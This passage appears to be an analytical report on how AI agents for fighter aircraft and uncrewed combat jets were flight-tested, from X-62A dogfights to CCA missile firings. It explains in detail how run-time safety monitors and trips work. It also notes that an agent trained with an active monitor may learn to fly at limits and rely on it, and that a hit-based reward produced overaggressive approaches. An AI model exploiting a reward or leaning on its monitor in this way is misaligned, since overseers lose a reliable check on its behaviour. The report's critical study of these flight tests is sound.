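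The first flight, in February 2025, tested basic skills: following waypoints, holding a heading, speed and height, and avoiding forbidden zones. In a second test, the MQ-20 flew a patrol in formation with a simulated copy of itself, called a "digital twin". This is a safe way to start testing formation flight, because a mistake can't cause a collision. But the twin flies exactly as the model predicts, and the hard part of formation flying is reacting to an aircraft that doesn't. The two BQM-177As were a tougher test of this. Shield AI's conclusion that autonomy can be fielded in months rather than years goes well beyond what either MQ-20 flight tested.

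Under its Talon IQ programme, Northrop Grumman installs mission software in the Model 437, a small jet built by its subsidiary Scaled Composites, and flies it with a test pilot aboard. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) gives the company's account of a three-hour flight on 15 April 2026. The pilot climbed to altitude and handed control to Northrop's software, Prism, which then loaded combat patrol programs from two other companies, Accelint and Applied Intuition, one after the other. The test supports the claim that software from different suppliers can share an aircraft and be swapped safely in flight, but Northrop did not report which company's program flew the patrol best.

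A pilot makes such an experiment much easier to approve, since someone can take over if a software change fails. But the experiment then leaves out part of the problem, because an uncrewed aircraft would have to detect the failure and return to a safe program without help.

Anduril's Hyperion campaign is the largest of these by the company's own numbers, with more than 200 live flights and 40,000 simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration in west Texas in September 2024. Anduril paid for the reporters' travel. Four small jets flew a patrol under the company's Lattice software. A technician gave orders by voice and keyboard, and one jet broke away to fire a simulated missile at a simulated intruder. The jets were smaller and simpler than the Fury, which later became the YFQ-44A, and Anduril simulated the combat aircraft sensors they did not carry.

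An Anduril engineer described simulations with one to ten attackers arriving from about 100 directions. That makes roughly 1,000 combinations, so 40,000 runs would allow 40 of each. This is a reasonable way to find situations in which the software fails, and the engineer said the team also altered its models instead of trusting them. The 200 flights could reveal faults in radio links, computers and flight controls that none of the simulations contained. But they were not 200 trials of one system, because the company used its private range to change the software and fly again within hours or days.

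Air & Space Forces Magazine also cautioned that the weather was perfect and that reporters couldn't know how much of the demonstration the company had programmed in advance. An Anduril vice president acknowledged that perfect satellite navigation and communications are "not reality", and said the company would do more testing without them as the software matured. After its first 200 flights, the programme therefore still had to do most of its testing with jamming, damaged sensors and confusing targets.

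## Fighter flights with a safety pilot aboard

The X-62A is the US Air Force's rebuilt F-16, with computers that can make it respond to the controls as a different aircraft would. The Air Force's Test Pilot School in California has used it for more than two decades to test new flight controls. In 2022 the Air Force gave it more computing power and an interface that lets an agent fly it while a safety pilot stays ready to take over. Agents could then manoeuvre hard at close range against a crewed fighter, which they had not done on any of the stand-in aircraft described above. Other agents have since flown a Swedish Gripen E and an F-16 from the ordinary American fleet.

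| Flights | Opponent | How the agent knew where it was | Result made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Supplied data | 12 flights, with "some differences" from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Supplied data | Closest approach, but not who won |
| Gripen E, May and June 2025 | Crewed Gripen, at least on the third flight | The aircraft's own sensors | Three flights completed |
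| X-62A, Have Remy, announced February 2026 | A missile, presumably simulated | Presumably supplied data | Over 100 test points, but no failure rate |
| X-62A, Have Heat, ended April 2026 | Crewed T-38 trainer | Infrared sensor | 27 intercepts, but not the number of attempts |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None reported | Not reported | An agent controlled the aircraft |

### The first flights, December 2022

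DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which also ran the AlphaDogfight contest, had planned to fly its agents on small aircraft before trying a full-size fighter. It skipped that stage because the X-62A was available. DARPA estimated in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its own agents and ACE's flew the X-62A on 12 shared flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. ACE's agents, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, flew dogfights against simulated opponents. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, so the two programmes sometimes finished their tests within hours of each other. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing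 the Face of Air Power* (2023) gives a total of more than 17 hours under an agent's control, or about 1.4 hours per flight if that total covers the same 12 flights.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not describe them. Shield AI, one of the contractors, later gave an example in *Autonomy for the World*. On early flights, pilots found that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance left, and the engineers built it into the training.

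The pilots' complaint makes sense for a gun fight. If an agent can score at distances between 900 and 150 metres, approaching from behind at 100 metres per second gives it 7.5 seconds to shoot before it must break away, while approaching at 30 metres per second gives it 25. Shield AI cites the episode as an example of simulation and flight failing to match "one-to-one", but the simulator's physics may have been right. A training reward based on hits, and not on how the approach would look to a pilot, could have produced the same behaviour, and a more accurate flight model would not have fixed it.

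### Twenty-one flights to a dogfight

The ACE team went from installing its first agents to flying them against a crewed F-16 in 21 test flights and less than a year (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The dogfights took place over about two weeks in September 2023.

The team began with defensive manoeuvres, in which the agent tries to escape an attacker. This was probably the safest place to start, because the human pilot following the agent could control the distance between the aircraft. The team then let the agent attack, which gave it more control over that distance, and built up to engagements that began nose to nose. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

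The rules still kept the aircraft much further apart than the simulated aircraft of 2020. Shield AI lists "knock-it-off" conditions that end an engagement at once, including descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft. The live dogfights therefore could not test whether the very close head-on passes that won AlphaDogfight would work in a real aircraft.

#### Retraining between flights

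The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and some changes took less than a day. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its engineers could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

Engineers would typically begin a change by searching a flight recording for a moment when the agent acted unwisely or the aircraft behaved in a way the simulator had not predicted. They would then adjust the simulator, the reward or a constraint, and retrain the agent. Shield AI's agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day, so an agent can get a great deal of practice overnight. The new version has to pass its checks before it flies. Shield AI expected its agents to kill the opponent in more than 90% of offensive fights and to die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones, and also measured how smoothly they used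 the controls.

These thresholds are less demanding than they look, because an offensive fight normally starts with the agent in the better position. An agent could pass at 90% and still lose half of the fights that start with neither side ahead. The agents kept changing over the 21 flights, so the flights are stronger evidence that a team can find and repair faults quickly than that the last version had few faults left.

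### What officials withheld

Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials cited national security in declining to give the ratio of wins to losses in the dogfights. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, said the agents had "performed well in general". Hefron told reporters that asking who won did not capture what the tests had accomplished.

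Hefron had a point, because the main purpose was to find out whether an agent could fly a fighter safely close to another one, and a score from fights under training rules would be a poor indicator of performance in war. But the score would have helped show how well the simulator predicted live results. Shield AI's agents needed a simulated kill rate above 90% before they flew. A live win rate of 85% for the same versions in comparable fights would mean the simulator was a good guide, and 40% would mean it was a poor one. Without the live rate and the number of fights behind it, nobody outside the programme can measure the gap between simulation and flight for the task on which ACE spent most of its effort.

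On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while agents flew parts of a dogfight. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test flight. This is persuasive evidence that officials trusted the combination of agent, automatic protections and pilot, but it was hardly a test of the agent's skill because the flight followed planned test points.

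### How the protections work

Valpiani also told reporters that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. The X-62A could fly with such software because its safety did not depend on how well the agent flew.

The safety pilot is the most obvious protection, but might fail to help. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, a hazard analysis by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) for a proposed formation-flying test, lists ways this could happen: the agent's behaviour might distract the pilot, the workload might be too high, or a hard turn might make the pilot faint.

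The X-62A therefore also has automatic "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s. They monitor more than 200 limits, according to the trade publication The Air Current. These limits apply to variables such as airspeed, roll rate, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the load on the airframe. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits are set within what an F-16 can do, which leaves room to recover.

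Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the school rated every test point low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. The team had also written safety rules into the agents' own software.

#### The switching rule

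Safety trips are one form of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes a case in which a human was flying instead of an agent. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot fainted in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

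Such a monitor must act before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set that are safe. A state is safe only if a backup manoeuvre can keep the vehicle inside its limits from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is not in a safe state, because no driver could stop it in time.

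The monitor applies a rule at every time step, which *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) sets out as a formula. In words, it is

command sent = the agent's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set

command sent = the backup command, otherwise

The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be one step later if it follows the agent's command. If the backup would still work from there, the monitor lets the command through. As long as the predictions are right, the aircraft never takes a step after which the backup would no longer work.

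Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude and the backup is to roll level and pull up. An aircraft flying at speed V dives at an angle γ (gamma) below the horizon. It needs t seconds to roll level, and its pull-up bends the flight path with acceleration a. The height it loses before it levels out is about

V t sin γ + (V²/a)(1 − cos γ)

At 250 metres per second, with one second to roll and a pull-up at 40 metres per second squared, an aircraft loses about 330 metres of altitude recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 1,000 from a 60-degree dive. The monitor has to take over at least that far above the minimum altitude, so an agent can keep control to a much lower altitude in a shallow dive than in a steep one.

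Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that such guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. In a 45-degree dive, the same formula gives an altitude loss of about 634 metres. If the real aircraft can manage an acceleration of only 30 metres per second squared, it loses about 787 metres and breaks the limit by about 150 metres, even though the monitor followed its rule.

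#### Blending instead of switching

A sudden change of control can spoil a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. In September 2024 the Test Pilot School flew a gentler system on the X-62A, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe. It mixes two commands,

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ (lambda) depends on h, the margin left before the backup would stop working:

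λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β (beta) sets how quickly the system steps in as the margin h shrinks. When h is large, λ is almost 0 and the pilot flies normally. If λ is one half at some margin, it is a quarter at twice that margin. When the margin runs out, λ reaches 1 and the backup has full control. The backup is a level turn back the way the aircraft came.

The system completed 14 test points on five flights while a pilot tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside a forbidden area. The aircraft did exceed a limit of 4 g by fractions of a g, because the software used too simple a model of how the controls respond. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 points as successes. That seems fair for so small an excess, but it shows how much a success rate can depend on how success is defined.

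The flights exposed other problems. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth. Near the lower limit, the system intervened earlier than it needed to. Its model included neither wind nor speed control, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

A human flew the aircraft in these flights, so they don't show how well the system would restrain an agent, which can change its commands many times a second and may find combinations that no pilot would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor that supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a model of the X-62A fitted to flight data.

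### What the protections hide

Run-time assurance makes fast retraining possible because the monitor doesn't depend on how the agent works. Engineers can replace the agent without verifying the monitor again. Without this separation, each of ACE's software changes might have needed a long safety review before the next flight.

An intervention, though, hides what would have happened without it, as it does with the braking monitor on a self-driving car. If an agent flies 100 test points and the monitor takes over in eight of them, the flights alone can't show whether the agent would have crashed in none of those eight, all of them, or some number in between. Simulating what would have happened means relying on the same simulator that the flights were supposed to check.

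Kohler reports that safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. These fights are therefore more informative than ones with many takeovers, because no pilot's intervention hid what the system would have done next. But he gives no figure for automatic trips, or for pilots' interventions on the flights that led up to the dogfights.

Testers can avoid hiding evidence of an agent's failures by having the monitor record without intervening. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe a 2015 Test Pilot School project, Have Raider, that did this on the same aircraft. An automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have intervened, while the safety pilot kept the aircraft safe. On the small uncrewed aircraft that ACE skipped, with nobody aboard and only empty ground below, testers might also have let an agent fly past a limit to see whether it recovered.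 Skipping them saved DARPA a year and gave it a much more realistic aircraft, which was probably worth it for learning about dogfights but not for learning how agents fail.

A monitor can also change what an agent learns. If the monitor is active during training and the reward does not penalise its interventions, the agent can learn to fly straight at a limit and rely on the monitor to turn it away. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned to fly one network trained with the monitor and another trained without it. They also proposed ending a training episode whenever a safety trip would have fired, which teaches the agent to stay clear of the limits. This is sensible for a test aircraft, but a commander might want to relax the limits in combat, and the agent would then enter conditions it had never practised.

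### Have Remy: evading a missile

Later projects used the X-62A for different tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) announced Have Remy, a project in which students at the Test Pilot School helped train an agent to evade a missile. The students defined the scenario, guided the agent's development in a detailed F-16 simulator, and then flew with it for more than 100 test points. The agent was Lockheed's first to control the X-62A directly.

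The company says the training took hours and included "billions of simulated missions". If each mission lasted just 30 seconds, one billion of them would total about 950 years of flying. To fit that into ten hours, the computers would have to run about 830,000 times faster than real time. That is about 8,000 times the speed at which the open-source BVR Sim ran a one-against-one fight on a desktop processor. Such a speed is possible with many processors and a simple model. Lockheed may also be counting something smaller than a complete engagement, as Heron probably did for its "4 billion simulations".

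Have Remy's most useful contribution may be its monitors, which compare the agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Lockheed does not explain how they work. A simple monitor might use the simulator to predict that a certain command will turn the aircraft at 14 to 16 degrees per second, and raise an alarm if the real aircraft turns at 12. Engineers could then recreate the flight in the simulator, find the cause and send a corrected agent to the aircraft. Lockheed says engineers did this within hours.

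Lockheed concludes that the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer" of the ability to evade missiles. The evidence it describes supports a narrower claim. The monitors could check whether the F-16 flew as expected, but not whether a real missile would have missed it, because the missile presumably existed only as data, both in training and in the air. If the model missile turned too slowly, it would have done so in both settings, and the monitors would have found perfect agreement between simulation and flight.

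The scenario also covers only part of missile evasion. The Aviationist points out that it involves chaff, flares and jamming as well as hard manoeuvres, and Lockheed mentions only the manoeuvres. The company published no failure rate, miss distances or comparison with a pilot's performance. The Aviationist also found it unclear whether the project alternated between flying and retraining many times or trained once and then flew. The 100 test points could therefore come from one agent or several.

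### Agents with live sensors

In its early flights, the X-62A's agent did not have to find its opponent. A computer supplied the opponent's position, or a human locked onto the target. Two later projects gave agents information from real sensors.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea in 2025. Helsing (2025) describes flights on 28 May and 3 June in which Centaur had full control, with a safety pilot aboard, and used the fighter's own sensors beyond visual range. Centaur determined when to shoot and cued the pilot to fire. Breaking Defense reports three flights in all, the third against a real Gripen D that Centaur's aircraft tracked with sensor data. On that flight, the testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions and switched off some of the data, according to Airframer.

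Accounts of these flights differ. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says the first two took place "via a simulator", which may mean only that the opponent was simulated. It says that on the third, a pilot followed Centaur's commands. If the pilot had moved the controls, the flight would have tested Centaur as an adviser, which is much easier to make safe. Helsing's own statement that the Gripen gave control to Centaur is more direct.

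Helsing also claims that Centaur gains decades of experience in 24 hours and already has "human-level capabilities" to control aircraft on complex missions. It gives no results to check the second claim against. The flights do support the more limited conclusion that a team can quickly connect a learned agent to a modern fighter's sensors and controls, since Saab and Helsing took less than six months from the first plans to the first flight.

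The Test Pilot School's Have Heat project tried something similar with one infrared sensor. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Lockheed reports 27 agent-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38, a small training jet, over eight flights ending in April 2026. The agent locked onto the target by itself. An infrared sensor detects heat and gives an accurate direction to the target, but it doesn't measure distance directly as a radar does. An aircraft can still intercept using direction alone. If the target stays at a constant bearing while the gap closes, the two aircraft are on a collision course, so the agent can turn until the bearing stops changing.

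This was an advance on the earlier flights because engine heat, haze and sensor errors all affected the agent's input. Lockheed says the agent closed the loop from sensor to action "reliably", but it does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted or what counted as an intercept. Twenty-seven successes would justify the word if there were 27 attempts, but not if there were 60. The reports also don't mention decoys or any attempt by the T-38 to escape.

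The Air Force expects to finish equipping the X-62A with its own radar by the end of 2026 and to begin more elaborate tests early in 2027. A separate project, Have Holidays, put an agent from an unnamed smaller contractor on the aircraft to test improved safety rules.

### Ordinary F-16s and combat beyond visual range

There is only one X-62A, and it is expensive to use. Search, the Air Force test pilot who wrote the Tunnel simulator, puts ACE's cost at tens of millions of dollars and reports that its flights took dozens of organisations months to plan. The Air Force and DARPA therefore converted several standard F-16s under the VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent was controlling one of them in flight. The conversion kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and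 agent control.

VENOM followed the staged order closely. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that its teams had run simulations since 2024 and spent months on ground tests. Pilots then flew the modified aircraft themselves in June to check that everything worked, and the agent took control a month later. So far the flights show that the equipment works, but they do not show that any agent fights well with it.

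DARPA will use the converted jets in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), on combat between groups of aircraft that can't see each other. AIR's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that testing would progress from single aircraft to several at once. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by agents as now routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Valpiani, who ran AIR until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in modern war.

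The move to longer range makes live flights less informative in one respect. In a gun fight, the outcome depends mostly on the two aircraft's positions, and a live flight shows whether the agent can actually get behind a crewed F-16. At long range, the outcome depends on which aircraft's radar detects the other first, whether jamming hides one of them, and whether a missile reaches its target. A test can fly several real fighters and still simulate all of these factors.

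Real sensors would fill part of this gap, but an enemy will attack the sensors too. Search gives examples of what can go wrong. Warning receivers report radars that aren't there, and infrared sensors lose targets that don't stand out against the sky. Without satellite navigation, an aircraft has to rely on instruments that may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, two aircraft could each be wrong about their position by about 740 metres after half an hour. If they drifted in opposite directions, the error in their relative position would be nearly 1.5 kilometres, which could ruin a coordinated attack by agents that had trained with perfect positions.

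Testers can imitate some of these problems by deleting or corrupting data before it reaches the agent, much as the Gripen team did. This method is cheap and safe, but it covers only the kinds of deception the testers think of. Human opponents in test flights also know the limits and have good reason to respect them, because a mistake could kill them. An enemy pilot might lead the agent towards the ground, approach closer than training rules allow, or pretend to flee.

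None of the dogfights or sensor tests involved a live weapon. A program decided whether the agent's simulated shots hit, and the Gripen's pilot received only a cue to fire. The Air Force intended the X-62A as one stage of testing. In a later version of Kohler's article, Chris Ristich of the Air Force Research Laboratory describes it as a way to explore new behaviour quickly after work in a digital test environment, with flights by uncrewed aircraft providing the "final validation".

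## Uncrewed combat aircraft and missile firings

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to intervene when the software does something unexpected, and a missile cannot be recalled once launched. The US Air Force introduced these two risks one at a time. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) flew first without weapons, then with missiles that could not leave the aircraft, and finally with a missile to fire.

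### From carrying a missile to firing one

The YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025. By late February 2026 it had carried Captive Air Training Missiles, inert versions of the AIM-120 that stay attached throughout the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. The Air Force expected the YFQ-42A to start carrying them soon afterwards.

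Carrying a missile changes how an aircraft handles, even if the missile is never fired. The YFQ-44A has one weapon mounting under each wing, and an AIM-120 weighs roughly 160 kilograms. If the aircraft carries two, each two metres from its centreline, and fires the left one, the remaining missile pulls the right wing down with a torque of about 3,100 newton-metres, or four times that in a 4 g turn. The flight controls have to cancel this at once. Engineers can measure much of this effect beforehand by flying with a single missile on one side, but those flights don't reproduce the jolt and exhaust of a launch, or the risk that the missile hits the aircraft just after release.

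The data-link checks came next. Before launch, an AIM-120 must receive the target's position and velocity from an outside source. Without launching the missile, testers can compare the data the aircraft sends with the data the missile's electronics receive, and check that an operator's order produces the right response. These checks would catch a late or garbled order, but not a fault that appears only when the missile separates from the connector that supplied its data.

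The live shot followed in July, about nine months after the first flight. The U.S. Air Force credits its test team with refining and validating "the models required for a safe live-fire execution", and General Dale White said the shot let the service "validate our digital integration models with actual data". The models therefore helped the team choose safe conditions for the shot, which then provided data to check the models. This approach is sound, but a team that fires only where its models predict a safe launch learns least about the conditions in which the models are most likely to be wrong, such as a launch in a hard turn. One shot also checks the models at only one combination of speed, height and load.

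The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November from the Navy's China Lake range in California, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the target was again digital. The main difference was that the missile came from a bay inside the aircraft. Rogoway explains that an aircraft carrying its weapons internally can keep its radar signature small. Internal carriage also makes the launch harder, because the doors have to open into the airstream and the missile has to clear a turbulent cavity without pitching up into the aircraft. The YFQ-44A's shot used the same type of missile but provided almost no evidence about launching from an internal bay.

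### The firing sequence, one step at a time

Anduril called the July shot "end-to-end". The table breaks the sequence into steps and shows how much of each was real.

| Step | What it involves | In the YFQ-44A's shot |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an object | Simulated: there was no object, and the software received a track |
| Identify | A person or program works out what the object is | Not tested: the testers had created the target |
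| Decide | Someone chooses whether to attack, and with what | Done by a human, with the answer planned in advance |
| Authorise | A person with the authority to do so permits the release | Done by a human |
| Release | The aircraft launches the missile | Real |
| Guide | The missile steers to the target | A real missile in flight, but nothing for its radar to find |
| Hit | The warhead explodes close enough to destroy the target | At most calculated: the missile was inert |

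The term "end-to-end" can describe quite different tests. In January 2022 a crewed F-15EX fighter fired its first AIM-120 over the Gulf of Mexico. Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022) quotes the test manager calling the event an "end-to-end verification of the entire weapons system". The F-15EX found a BQM-167 target drone with its own sensors, tracked it and fired. The Air Force watched the missile fly towards the drone, judged the test successful and ended the missile's flight early. Unlike the YFQ-44A's shot, the F-15EX's tested detection and tracking against a real object, though neither aircraft destroyed anything.

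The Air Force has been most explicit about the authorisation step, stating that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In July a person gave the order and the aircraft carried it out. The order was sent beyond line of sight, with no direct radio path between the operator and the aircraft. This is useful evidence about communications and control.

The test is much weaker evidence about human judgment. The operator knew that the track came from a program and that the plan was to shoot at it, so the operator had no wrong target to refuse. The public accounts also describe only an order to fire. An order to cancel is just as important for keeping a human in charge and, unlike an order to fire, it has a deadline. If the link drops for five seconds after the operator changes their mind, the missile may already have gone.

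### Digital and physical targets

A digital target is a program that calculates the position and velocity of an imaginary aircraft at each moment and sends them to the mission software in the same form as a track from a real radar. After launch, an AIM-120 normally flies towards a predicted meeting point, and the launching side can send it corrections by radio, which matter because small errors grow. A target flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so an error of one degree in its estimated heading puts the prediction off by about 260 metres. Near the end of its flight, the missile turns on its own radar to find the target, but with a digital target there is no aircraft for that radar to detect.

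Engineers can still calculate a miss distance by comparing the missile's recorded path with the program's record of the target, but they need accurate clocks. At a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second, a timing difference of a hundredth of a second between the two recordings changes the calculated distance by ten metres.

A digital target was a reasonable choice for a first shot. It costs almost nothing, leaves no debris and can repeat exactly the same path in the next test. The Air Force already knows a great deal about the AIM-120's radar because crewed fighters have been firing the missile for decades. The test used the real aircraft and its real connections, which were the new parts.

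Tracking error is the main thing missing from tests against digital targets. The track matches the target's programmed position unless testers add errors deliberately. With a real drone, the track can show the wrong position, and the missile may then miss. Two aircraft flying close together can also appear as a single track.

Two other countries had already fired missiles at physical drones from aircraft of this kind. On 8 December 2025, Australia's Boeing-built MQ-28A fired an AIM-120 at the Woomera range in South Australia and destroyed a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet target, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025). Turkey's Kızılelma launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles the same month, one of them at a target drone, according to Trevithick. He gives no target for the other missile, and the conditions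 of the Turkish test are less well documented.

| Aircraft | Missile and how it was carried | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15EX, crewed, January 2022 | AIM-120D | Physical drone, found by the fighter's sensors | Missile flight ended early; test judged successful |
| Kızılelma, late 2025 | Two Gökdoğans | Physical drone for one missile | Drone shot down |
| MQ-28A, December 2025 | AIM-120, external | Physical jet drone | Drone destroyed |
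| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Inert AIM-120, under the wing | Digital | Missile fired as ordered |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | AIM-120, internal bay | Digital | Missile fired |

A hit on a real drone is stronger evidence than a launch at a digital one, because the track, the launch, and the missile's flight and radar all had to work together well enough. An error in any of them that no simulation included could have made the missile miss. The Australian and Turkish tests therefore tested more of the firing sequence than either American one.

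However, a hit doesn't show which machine or person found the target. The MQ-28A's shot used what Defense-Aerospace calls a "crewed-uncrewed setup", in which a crewed aircraft can supply the track. There was also little doubt about the target's identity, because test ranges keep other traffic away for safety and the target drone is usually the only possible target in the area. A hit under these conditions shows that the missile is accurate, but not that the system can tell a target from an airliner, a friendly fighter or a decoy.

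### Which software was flying?

In February 2026 the YFQ-44A flew with both Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice on a single flight, and Anduril reported that Lattice completed the same test points as Hivemind. This is a very good way to compare two agents, because the airframe and sensors were identical and the weather was nearly so. The main difference was that Lattice flew later, with less fuel. A table of how closely each program held its assigned path would have been more informative than many separate flights, but Anduril announced only that both had completed the test points.

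The Air Force was not considering Lattice for Increment 1, the first batch of CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Yet Lattice received the target track for the July shot. If the Air Force has kept to its plan, the production aircraft will carry mission software that was not used in the YFQ-44A's first firing. The evidence about the missile leaving the wing still applies, because the airflow there doesn't depend on the software, but the evidence about the path from track to launch is harder to apply. The common architecture, A-GRA, should mean that both programs exchange the same messages with the aircraft, but someone still has to check this, at least on a ground rig.

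Less information is public about the other aircraft. In February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours under Sidekick, a Collins Aerospace program, while an operator on the ground sent it commands, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). When the company announced the November shot, it named neither the mission software nor the source of the track.

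General Atomics had already switched between programs in flight in 2025, using Hivemind and a program of its own on the MQ-20 Avenger, its older stand-in drone. The February repeat on a CCA showed that the method also worked on a faster, newer aircraft. A speaker quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes a gradual build-up that starts with questions as basic as "Can you fly? Can you avoid other aircraft?" The eventual aim is software as good as a "highly proficient fighter pilot". Completing the same test points with two programs is an early step in that build-up.

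### Orders from a fighter, and tactics in a group

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave "high-level directives" and the software interpreted them and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This followed the staged order, as General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris had already connected an F-22 to the MQ-20 in 2025, when the pilot commanded the drone from a tablet.

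A high-level directive leaves more decisions to the software than an order to fly to a certain point. If the pilot tells it to guard an area to the north, the software must plan a patrol route, decide how far to chase an intruder, and avoid the F-22 along the way. It can get any of these choices wrong even when the radio link works perfectly. The test therefore depended on both whether the order arrived and whether the aircraft did what the pilot meant. Public accounts report in general terms that both happened, but they do not give the number of directives or describe any cases in which the pilot had to repeat or correct one.

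An F-22 has one seat, so the pilot must direct the drones while flying the fighter. If each directive takes ten seconds of reading and tapping, and each of four drones needs one every minute, the pilot spends 40 seconds of every minute directing drones. A test with one drone in calm conditions lets engineers measure how long each directive takes, but it can't show how the pilot would handle this workload in combat.

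On 26 October several CCAs flew together under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced the flight in November, and *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) calls it the programme's first of its kind. The company also said that Hivemind had carried out an F-22 pilot's directives (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*).

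UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft took part or which models they were. How hard the task was depends heavily on the number. A group of n aircraft contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that have to stay apart, which is one pair for two aircraft, six for four and 28 for eight. Tactics also become more complicated with more aircraft. Two aircraft might approach an enemy from different sides so that it can't turn away from both. With four, the software also has to assign targets among them, and reassign them whenever an aircraft loses its link or runs low on fuel.

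Still, this flight went further than the Avenger's formation flight with a simulated copy of itself, because the other aircraft were real. This flight is weaker evidence about the tactics, since Shield AI's announcement does not include a score against an opponent.

No reported test has combined all the connections needed for an attack in which a fighter pilot directs a group of CCAs and one of them fires. The July shot involved one aircraft, Lattice and a real missile. The F-22 test involved one aircraft, Hivemind and simulated combat, and the formation test added more aircraft. Shield AI also expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That pace would help find faults, but a missile costs too much to fire after every update. Most versions would therefore reach the front line with launch results only from earlier versions.

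### Golden Horde: when the weapons cooperate

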